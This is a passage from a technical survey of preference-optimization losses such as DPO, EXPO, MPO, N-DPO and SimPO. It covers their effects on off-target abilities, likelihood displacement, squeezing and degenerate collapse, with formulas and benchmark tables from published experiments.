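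The second EXPO loss works more like a regression. Write $s_\theta$ for the trained model's probability of the chosen answer divided by its total for the two answers, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the same share in the reference model. The loss for one pair is

$$\big(s_\theta - [\lambda\, s_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Each label counts as a full vote for the chosen answer. Averaged over many labels, the model's target for A is $\lambda$ times the reference model's share plus $1-\lambda$ times people's preference for A. On the good prompt both are 2/3, so the target is also 2/3. On the bad prompt with $\lambda = 0.2$, the target is 0.6. Every term in this version needs labelled pairs, so none can directly protect other tasks.

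Both guarantees depend on the labels appearing in the right proportions. If the good prompt has only one label, for A, the first loss with $\lambda = 0.05$ is lowest when A has a probability of 98%, not 67%. A language model may average over labels on similar prompts, which would reduce this effect, but the proof assumes the full preference distribution. For datasets with one label per prompt, EXPO's guarantee that good answers are left alone is therefore weaker than it appears in theory.

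### Tests on real preference data

Hu and colleagues also trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the datasets' chosen answers. Both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The regression version of EXPO and DPO had almost the same raw win rate, 14.64% and 14.62%. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the win rates were 20.32% for EXPO, 16.71% for DPO and 13.31% for IPO.

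The results don't directly measure the loss of other abilities, because a win rate reflects how well the model does what preference training was meant to improve. None of these tests checked whether EXPO preserved arithmetic, translation or any other off-target ability better than DPO.

In a smaller experiment that is more relevant to the theorem, Hu and colleagues drew 25 answers to each HH-RLHF test prompt and measured how varied they were. About 29% of two-word sequences were distinct after DPO, compared with 35% and 33% after the two EXPO losses. We would expect this difference if DPO concentrates probability on a few favoured answers, but the experiment did not separate good prompts from bad ones.

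### Does the theorem explain lost abilities?

The two-prompt problem does not by itself explain the loss of other abilities. The prompts that the model already answered well are part of the preference data, whereas an off-target task is by definition outside it. In the two-prompt experiment, each prompt also had its own three parameters, so training on one could not affect the other. If Hu and colleagues had added a third prompt that asked for a sum and had no preference pairs, DPO would have left its answer unchanged.

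The theorem matters for language models because they share weights between prompts. At the start of training on the good prompt, DPO's average update moves the weights in the direction $\tfrac{\beta}{6}(g_A - g_B)$, where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. Under EXPO, the updates from people who chose A and people who chose B cancel exactly. DPO therefore changes shared weights for prompts that needed no correction, and each change can help or hurt arithmetic through the inner product described earlier. The theorem identifies an avoidable source of interference, but it does not give the size or sign of the effect on other tasks.

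It is also debatable whether raising the ratio from 2:1 to 2048:1 does harm. Rafailov and colleagues argue for sharpening in their introduction, since nobody wants a model to repeat a misconception in half of its answers just because half of people believe it. But Hu and colleagues are concerned with prompts that have several good answers. If people like two replies almost equally and dislike a third, a model that always writes the slight favourite has lost useful variety.

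Whether sharpening does harm depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a story, the loss of variety matters. If it asks for a sum, sharpening the right answer helps when the model samples its answers at random, and makes no difference when the model always writes its most probable answer, since A was already the most probable. Sharpening good answers therefore can't account for a fall in mathematics scores. Something else has to make wrong answers become more probable than right ones, and interference between prompts is a more likely cause.

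Some newer evidence favours DPO. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 mathematics problems that it had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected each wrong solution with as few edits as possible, which gave pairs of similar answers in nearly the model's own words. SFT on the corrected solutions steadily lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. DPO on the pairs kept the score stable, with a slight rise.

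To find out why, Lin and Han trained another copy on the corrected solutions alone, but with the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta d_w)$, where $d_w$ is the rise in the chosen answer's log-probability over the reference model. This copy also kept its IFEval score, so the rejected answers were not what protected the score. Lin and Han credit the comparison with the reference model, which SFT lacks and which makes each update shrink as the model learns the answer.

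This can fit with the theorem, because the theorem describes the point where DPO's loss is lowest, and the brake slows training long before it reaches that point. A weak brake may also be enough when the pairs are close to what the model would write anyway. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting after post-training, also found DPO more conservative than fine-tuning on instructions in a controlled comparison. Neither result shows that DPO is harmless on other data, and Kim and colleagues' DPO run on HH-RLHF lowered IFEval by almost 10 points.

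### Adding data from outside the preference set

An older experiment comes closer to testing a penalty on other tasks. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argued in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, first posted in 2023, that DPO and IPO fail to keep a model near its reference because they compare the two models only on the preference pairs. Their method, MPO, adds a term for other data.

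The first term of MPO's loss raises the chosen answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. One version of this term is identical to the first term of EXPO. The second term raises the log-probability of the earlier SFT examples, and an optional third does the same for pretraining text. Jiang and colleagues describe the second term as a KL penalty. The reference model was trained to imitate those SFT examples, so they stand in for answers it would write. In practice, the term replays old training data, much as PPO-ptx does, and doesn't require keeping a reference model in memory.

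They tested it on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT, they used HellaSwag's training data in one run and MetaMathQA, a collection of math problems with solutions, in another. They then trained each model for one pass over HH-RLHF with DPO, IPO or MPO. Scores are percentages, and the two TruthfulQA rows are two ways of scoring the same test.

| SFT data | Benchmark | After SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO |
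|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| | TruthfulQA 1 | 28.0 | 35.3 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| | TruthfulQA 2 | 43.5 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| MetaMathQA | GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| | MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| | TruthfulQA 1 | 31.2 | 35.1 | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| | TruthfulQA 2 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 48.5 |

DPO lowered the model's score by about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on both MATH (competition problems) and HellaSwag. With MPO, the model lost 1 point on MATH and gained 2 on both GSM8K and HellaSwag. It also kept most of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which Jiang and colleagues treat as related to the preference data. The baseline is the model just before preference training, so the drops under DPO are collateral degradation from that training, not an effect of SFT.

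However, a separate run showed almost no losses under DPO. In that run, Jiang and colleagues used the chosen answers from HH-RLHF for SFT and gave MPO no extra data. The table shows selected benchmarks and the average of all the scores.

| Benchmark | After SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO without extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.4 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 83.0 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 85.3 |
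| HellaSwag | 77.3 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| RTE | 66.1 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 73.7 |
| WiC (word meanings in context) | 57.7 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 73.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Average of all scores | 58.3 | 62.0 | 59.1 | 62.0 |

DPO raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3 to 82.0 when the model had not trained on HellaSwag, but lowered it from 84.1 to 80.1 when it had. The final scores are close, which suggests that DPO removed some of the skill gained from recent training on the benchmark rather than the model's general ability to complete everyday stories. Skills learned in a short round of SFT may be easier to disturb than those learned in pretraining.

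MPO also had an advantage because its preference training replayed data made for the benchmarks used in the test, while DPO's and IPO's did not. That would explain why its HellaSwag and GSM8K scores rose above the SFT model's. A fairer comparison would add the same replay term to DPO. The experiment is good evidence that replaying a task's data protects performance on that task, but weak evidence that MPO's preference loss is better than DPO's. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the amount or weight of the replayed data, and they warn that the model could overfit to it.

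EXPO's penalty needs no old training data, because the reference model generates the answers. But it preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its abilities. If the reference model gets a sum right 60% of the time, keeping each answer as probable as it was also preserves the 40% error rate.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a remedy for use in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model splits into three parts, which measure differences in how often the two models are right, how they divide probability among right answers, and how they divide it among wrong ones. The paper's penalty, CoKL, keeps only the second part. If the reference model solves an arithmetic problem by one method twice as often as by another, CoKL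 penalizes changes to that 2-to-1 ratio but not a rise in the overall success rate from 60% to 90%.

Before training, the reference model writes several answers to each prompt in a separate retention set, and a checker removes the wrong ones. The penalty then compares the remaining answers with correct answers from the model being trained. In experiments on models of several sizes, this method balanced learning a new task with keeping old abilities better than existing penalties did. The experiments did not use preference pairs. Because the method needs a checker, it suits arithmetic and strict output formats better than translation.

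## When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer

Because DPO's loss depends only on the preference margin, training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability must go to other text. This likelihood displacement is harmless if the other text paraphrases the chosen answer. If the text is gibberish or means the opposite of the chosen answer, the training has failed, but the failure can't be detected from the loss.

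### One pair in numbers

To predict the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector, and the inner product of that vector with the hidden state is the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them to get probabilities.

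Suppose a preference pair has "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In this toy example, the output vectors have two components, one for negation and one for emphasis, and training changes only the hidden state. DPO then moves the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is $(2,0)-(3,1)=(-1,-1)$. The table shows the result after the hidden state moves by $(-1,-1)$.

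| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 1) | −4 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 5% | 76% |

The margin is now 2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.598. The training worked by DPO's measure, but the model now usually answers "Yes". "Never" is more strongly negative than "No" here, so moving away from "Never" also moves the model away from negation.

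Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this also happens in real models. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, they trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to as low as 1%, while "Yes" became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the answers that became more likely. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

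Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, or to training with many pairs and long answers. None of those conditions is necessary, because training on a single pair with one-token answers is enough to produce it.

### Which pairs cause displacement

The inner-product formula for interference gives a condition for longer answers. If we put the chosen answer in the place of the off-target answer, one DPO step changes its log-probability in proportion to

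$$\langle g_w, g_w\rangle - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

Each training update has one part that raises the probability of the chosen answer and another that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The second part also lowers the chosen answer's probability when the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $g_w$ for the chosen answer and $g_l$ for the rejected one, have a positive inner product. If $g_w^\top g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen answer loses probability overall.

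Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score from a similar analysis. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states as it reads the chosen answer token by token, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues tested whether a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with AI-written ratings, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more log-probability its chosen answers lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers gained log-probability.

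The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, although *Smaug* (2024) had linked the problem to pairs with few differences. Most hidden states have positive inner products with each other, so a long rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length when they filtered data.

### Training a model to refuse made it comply

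In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model marked refusals as better than other answers, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran DPO on these pairs.

On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, similar to each other in the way "No" and "Never" are. Training that made one refusal less likely also made refusals in general less likely.

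The pairs covered refusal itself, so this drop isn't collateral degradation in the strict sense. It does show that the loss can improve while the behaviour being trained gets worse. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping 15% also raised them, but with larger shares the rates dropped again. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved instruction-following and benchmark scores, so displacement may frequently be benign.

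### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism depends on how unlikely the rejected answer already is. If a gradient step lowers the log-probability of token $l$ and can change each logit freely, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta(1-\pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's current probability. Every other logit rises, but the likeliest token's logit rises most. The next table applies one large step with $\eta = 1$ to four made-up tokens.

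| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of the unlikely token D also cuts the probabilities of B and C by more than half, even though they were not targeted, and all the probability they lose goes to A. Lowering the probability of A does not have this side effect. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the first pattern the squeezing effect. It is most severe when the rejected answer is unlikely and the model already gives another output a high probability.

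DPO also pushes up the chosen answer. When the chosen and rejected answers are each one token long and follow the same prompt, the side effects on other logits cancel exactly, so squeezing does not occur. Real answers diverge after a few words, so DPO pushes down later rejected tokens at positions where it pushes nothing up. The side effects then no longer cancel, and squeezing can occur.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and various other texts. During DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less probable. They also measured the log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. The total for these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data,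 faster than SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers. A model that puts more and more probability on its most probable tokens can easily start repeating phrases.

Their remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely when DPO pushed them down. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO, its answers beat those of a model trained the ordinary way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* links squeezing in models that read images to the same cause, rejected answers that are too easy to recognise as bad.

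On-policy pairs should reduce squeezing, since a model assigns fairly high probability to its own answers. But the refusal pairs were on-policy and still caused severe displacement, while pairs from other models in the same experiment did not. The difference is that most of the on-policy pairs contained two refusals. A developer who avoids unlikely rejected answers can therefore still end up with pairs whose two answers are too similar.

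### Does the lost probability go to one answer or many?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe DPO training as a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, a degradation into merely suppressing rejected answers, and a dispersion of probability over answers outside the dataset. They start from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

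If the chosen answer has a probability of 90% and the rejected one 1%, the derivative for the rejected answer is 90 times larger than for the chosen one. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero.

This exaggerates the imbalance in an actual training step. Training changes probabilities only through the weights, and the DPO gradient multiplies both log-probability gradients by the same factor. For a single token with probability $p$, the absolute values of the log-probability gradient with respect to the logits sum to $2(1-p)$. That is 0.2 for the 90% token and 1.98 for the 1% token, a ratio of about 10. The rejected token's gradient is still larger, but this sum can never exceed 2.

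In a toy network with four prompts and ten answers, the chosen answers first gained probability and later lost it to two answers that never appeared in the preference pairs. Yan and colleagues say that the lost probability spreads randomly, whereas Ren and Sutherland say that it goes mainly to the most likely output. A network with only two unseen answers is too small to settle the disagreement. Both outcomes may also occur at different positions in a text, depending on how confident the model is at each position.

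Their experiments with language models support the advice to use on-policy pairs, at least for the smaller model. They trained Baichuan2 models on maths problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. The table gives the percentage of solutions that got full marks.

| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
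| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B model got worse at the maths it was training on when the rejected answers were off-policy. The 33B model did not, and it improved when both the preferred and rejected answers were off-policy. The off-policy rejected answers came from a weaker model, so they differed in quality as well as probability.

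### Three ways to hold up the chosen answer

The simplest fix adds an SFT retention term to the loss, as Pang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did in 2024:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the earlier worked example, the chosen and rejected answers start with log-probabilities of −42 and −40. The DPO loss is 0.474 whether they move to −41 and −44 or to −44 and −47. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the retention term adds 4.1 in the first case and 4.4 in the second, so training now favours the first. Like ordinary SFT, the term keeps pushing up the chosen answer's probability even after it has risen above its starting point.

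DPO-Positive, which *Smaug* introduced, acts only when the chosen answer falls below the reference model's probability. It replaces the margin $m$ in the DPO loss with

$$m - \lambda \max(0, -d_w)$$

where $d_w$ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss stays at 0.474 when the chosen answer rises by 1. When the chosen answer falls by 2, the adjusted margin is $5 - 10 = -5$ and the loss jumps to 0.974.

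N-DPO constrains the two answers together. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty for any change in their combined probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{N-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

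Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $\bar\pi$ is a typical probability per token. The DPO part uses the same length-normalised probabilities. If their sum stays fixed, the model can widen the margin only by raising the chosen answer's probability while lowering the rejected one's. In the example, with 20 tokens per answer, the penalty is $0.005\lambda$ if the chosen answer's probability rises and $0.050\lambda$ if both probabilities fall.

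Im and colleagues justify this as a way to stop probability from shifting to answers outside the pair. The length-normalised version does so only loosely, because the typical token probabilities of two answers can be 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to 1.3, while a total probability cannot exceed 1.

### What happened to benchmark scores

Im and colleagues trained three models for one pass over UltraFeedback and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, science and commonsense. The table shows how many points the average score changed from the reference model's, with the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in brackets.

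| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 (18.2) | 0 (18.8) | 0 (4.5) |
| DPO | −2.80 (23.7) | −3.25 (21.7) | −1.58 (9.0) |
| N-DPO | −0.98 (25.5) | +3.04 (25.0) | +0.72 (9.9) |
| DPO with SFT retention term | +3.88 (20.1) | +0.53 (4.1) | −4.89 (2.7) |
| DPO-Positive | +0.81 (18.2) | +1.38 (15.9) | +1.28 (4.4) |

On Mistral, N-DPO reduced the drop in benchmark scores from 2.80 points to 0.98 and still improved the win rate. The retention term raised Mistral's benchmark scores by 3.88 points but lowered OLMo's by 4.89. On Llama, it left the scores almost unchanged while the win rate fell from 18.8% to 4.1%. DPO-Positive protected benchmark scores on all three models, largely because it changed the models less. Its win rates never rose noticeably above the reference model's.

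Some individual scores also changed much more than the averages. Llama lost 9.5 points on both ARC-Easy and WinoGrande under DPO but gained 4.7 on MMLU and 6.4 on HellaSwag. A loss of general ability would not normally raise a knowledge test score by almost 5 points, so part of the change may be in how the models respond to each test's format.

It's less clear that N-DPO worked by preventing displacement. On Llama, Im and colleagues found that a few tokens accounted for much of the fall in log-probability under DPO, and that N-DPO reduced those extreme drops. But on Mistral, the average token they analysed lost 0.48 in log-probability under N-DPO and only 0.30 under DPO, and the largest drops were also bigger under N-DPO. Some of that fall is intended if the tokens include rejected answers. Still, N-DPO preserved more of the benchmark score than DPO did, despite the larger drop in log-probability.

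N-DPO also used a learning rate three times as high and a different $\beta$. Im and colleagues tested length normalisation without the penalty but report only AlpacaEval scores, so the benchmark improvement could come from either the normalisation or the penalty. A November 2026 study of Qwen3.5-4B gives another reason for doubt, because training still damaged performance on other tasks even when it held the probability of the chosen answer steady.

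### Sparing the useful parts of a rejected answer

A rejected answer to a maths problem may contain nine correct lines and one mistake, but DPO pushes down the probability of every token in it. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) reduces this push on tokens that the model also needs for good answers.

For each rejected token $t$, they compute the gradient $g_t$ of its log-probability. They compare it with the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair, $g_{\text{pair}}$, and with the average chosen gradient across the dataset, $g_{\text{all}}$:

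$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t, g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t, g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high $s_t$ means that suppressing a rejected token would also suppress preferred behaviour, so the token's weight $w_t$ in the loss is small. The calculation uses the same inner product that predicts interference between tasks, but compares rejected tokens with preferred answers. The safety methods covered later use gradients to protect separate off-target tasks.

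The weights depend on context. In one rejected answer about oxides, the word "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was wrong. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 for a training run, but developers can reuse the weights.

The experiments used an SFT version of OLMo 3 7B and 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. At $\beta = 0.1$, plain DPO raised the average score from 39.86 to 41.02. GAW-PO raised it to 41.99, but with a learning rate five times as high as DPO's.

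A sweep of $\beta$ with equal learning rates is more informative. Plain DPO and GAW-PO performed similarly at large $\beta$. As $\beta$ decreased, DPO peaked near 0.02, then lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002, which was higher than DPO's best result in the sweep.

Dutulescu and colleagues also tried random weights and a uniform weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights, to separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of pushing less overall. The last three columns are for $\beta = 0.002$.

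| Benchmark | Before DPO | Gradient-based weights | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.7 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.4 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 68.8 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 56.4 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
| Average of 11 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

Roughly halving the weight on every rejected token was enough to avoid the collapse, possibly because uneven weights penalise a fall in probability that both answers share. If the chosen and rejected answers both lose 10 in log-probability, the ordinary margin stays the same. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected answer, the margin falls by $10 - 4.89 = 5.11$, and the loss rises.

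The choice of tokens mattered mostly for code. The HumanEval+ score fell 6 points below the starting model's with uniform weights and 15 points below it with random weights, even though the average over all benchmarks rose. Gradient-based weights raised the score above the starting model's. Rejected programs often contain a lot of correct code, so indiscriminately lowering the probability of their tokens is especially harmful.

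### A shift that ranking losses hardly penalise

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied an extreme form of shared decline. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers to driving prompts by how severe the physical consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote its own answers, almost all of them degenerated into repetitions of the token "textt".

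To find out why, Li and colleagues compared the hidden states just before the output layer in the original and trained models. Much of the difference was a single vector, the same at every position, on every prompt, and in both chosen and rejected answers. They call it the common-mode offset. In four collapsing runs, adding this vector to the original model's hidden states lowered the log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on this margin therefore does very little to stop the shift.

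The offset raises the logits of tokens whose output vectors point in a similar direction, and one of these tokens can eventually become more likely than any the model would normally write. Adding the offset to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect from the collapsed model's logits cut the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the offset causes the collapse.

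Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in this way, most onto a single token and two onto forms of one word, such as "crash". Before training, the token that later dominated typically had a logit 17 to 39 below that of the top token. This differs from squeezing, which favours tokens that were already likely.

Ordinary DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Li and colleagues explain this by how far each loss keeps pushing to widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. They estimate this limit as $5/\beta$ per token for a loss that averages log-probabilities over the answer, and $5/(\beta|y|)$ for one that sums them, as DPO does. Their ranking loss averaged them and had a $\beta$ of 0.12, so it pushed toward a margin of about 42 per token. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and answers of 182 tokens stops at about 0.3. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss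 did not prevent the collapse, so DPO's stability does not come from its comparison with a reference model.

The same formula gives about 14 per token for DPO with $\beta = 0.002$ on answers of that length. This is a plausible explanation for DPO's collapse in the GAW-PO sweep, but it does not show that those models had a large offset.

SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities and uses no reference model. A Llama-2 model trained with SimPO on the usual amount of data produced strings of unrelated words as probability spread across the vocabulary, which resembles the dispersion that Yan and colleagues describe. With three times the training and updates to all the weights, the model collapsed into repetition instead.

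Li and colleagues also tested an SFT retention term, N-DPO and DPO-Positive, which are remedies that keep answer probabilities up. With Llama-2 and three times the usual training on the driving data, 71% to 81% of the displaced probability still went to one rare token under these remedies. They measured this inside rejected answers, which a trained model should seldom write. In the model's own writing, 2% of answers were degenerate with the retention term, 18% with N-DPO and 24% with DPO-Positive. Their own method, which hides the offset from the loss and penalises it directly, stopped probability from collecting on a rare token but left 6% to 12% of answers degenerate, so the retention term did very well here for a developer who cares mainly about readable output.

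Held-out ranking accuracy stays high during all this because, like the loss, it compares the two answers with each other and ignores how probable they are overall. If the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.2, the model ranks them correctly, and it still does if both fall by 30, to −30.8 and −31.2. The test also scores only the answers it is given, without having the model generate any text, so it cannot reveal that some third text has become far more likely than either. The gain $R$ that Kim and colleagues report alongside benchmark losses is a ranking accuracy of this kind.

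Across 17 Llama-2 training runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out answers most accurately tended to write worse answers, as scored by two public reward models (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79). The runs differed in their losses and length of training, and more aggressive training probably improved ranking while harming writing. The correlations therefore don't show that better ranking itself makes writing worse.

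Generating a few answers during training would reveal a collapse once it had begun. The offset can give an earlier warning, and computing it requires only the original and current models. Li and colleagues checked nine model families every 50 steps. In seven of them, the token that later took over was already among the eight tokens that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps before the takeover.

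## Mathematics and knowledge scores of open chat models under competing objectives

A chat model that has lost some of its arithmetic ability still writes fluently, so reading a few answers may not reveal the loss. Researchers usually test for it by training an open model on general preference pairs, most often the 61,000 or so in UltraFeedback, and comparing its scores on GSM8K, MMLU and similar benchmarks before and after. GSM8K scores rise in some published results and fall in others, even with the same base model and preference pairs.

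### SimPO and the fall on GSM8K

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a preference loss that needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the trained model's average log-probabilities per token for the chosen and rejected answers, and the constant $\gamma$ sets how large a lead the chosen answer should have.

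In the earlier worked example, DPO moved the chosen and rejected answers to log-probabilities of −41 and −44. If each answer has 20 tokens, the averages are −2.05 and −2.20. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the value inside SimPO's sigmoid is $2 \times 0.15 - 1 = -0.7$ and its loss is 1.10, compared with 0.474 for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. DPO measures progress from a reference model that favoured the rejected answer, while SimPO measures only the current gap, which is still too small to meet the margin set by $\gamma$. On this pair, SimPO's gradient is about 1.8 times as large as DPO's.

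The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues argued that a small learning rate, varied training data and the natural robustness of language models would prevent forgetting without one.

The comparison covers four models, each trained for one pass over the data. Two had already undergone SFT on UltraChat, a set of chat conversations, and were then trained on the answers in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. The other two were finished Instruct models, trained on pairs of their own answers ranked by a reward model. The table shows GSM8K scores for eight of the nine objectives compared. KTO uses answers labelled individually as good or bad, and the last four objectives include an SFT term on the chosen answer.

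| Objective | Mistral-7B SFT | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B SFT | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
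| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

The Llama-3 SFT model's final scores range from 22.7 to 50.0 across objectives, so the objective seems to matter a great deal. Including an SFT term usually helped, but RRHF has one too, and the Mistral SFT model trained with it ended at 4.8. Training on preference pairs made from the model's own answers did not prevent the losses either. DPO's worst result, a fall of 19 points, was on Llama-3 Instruct, which was trained on such pairs.

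Other abilities held up much better. MMLU fell by less than 3 points in every run, and TruthfulQA often rose by 8 points or more. After SimPO, the Llama-3 SFT model's GSM8K score dropped by 15 points, but its average over six benchmarks rose by 1.1, so the average alone does not show the loss.

### Halving the learning rate

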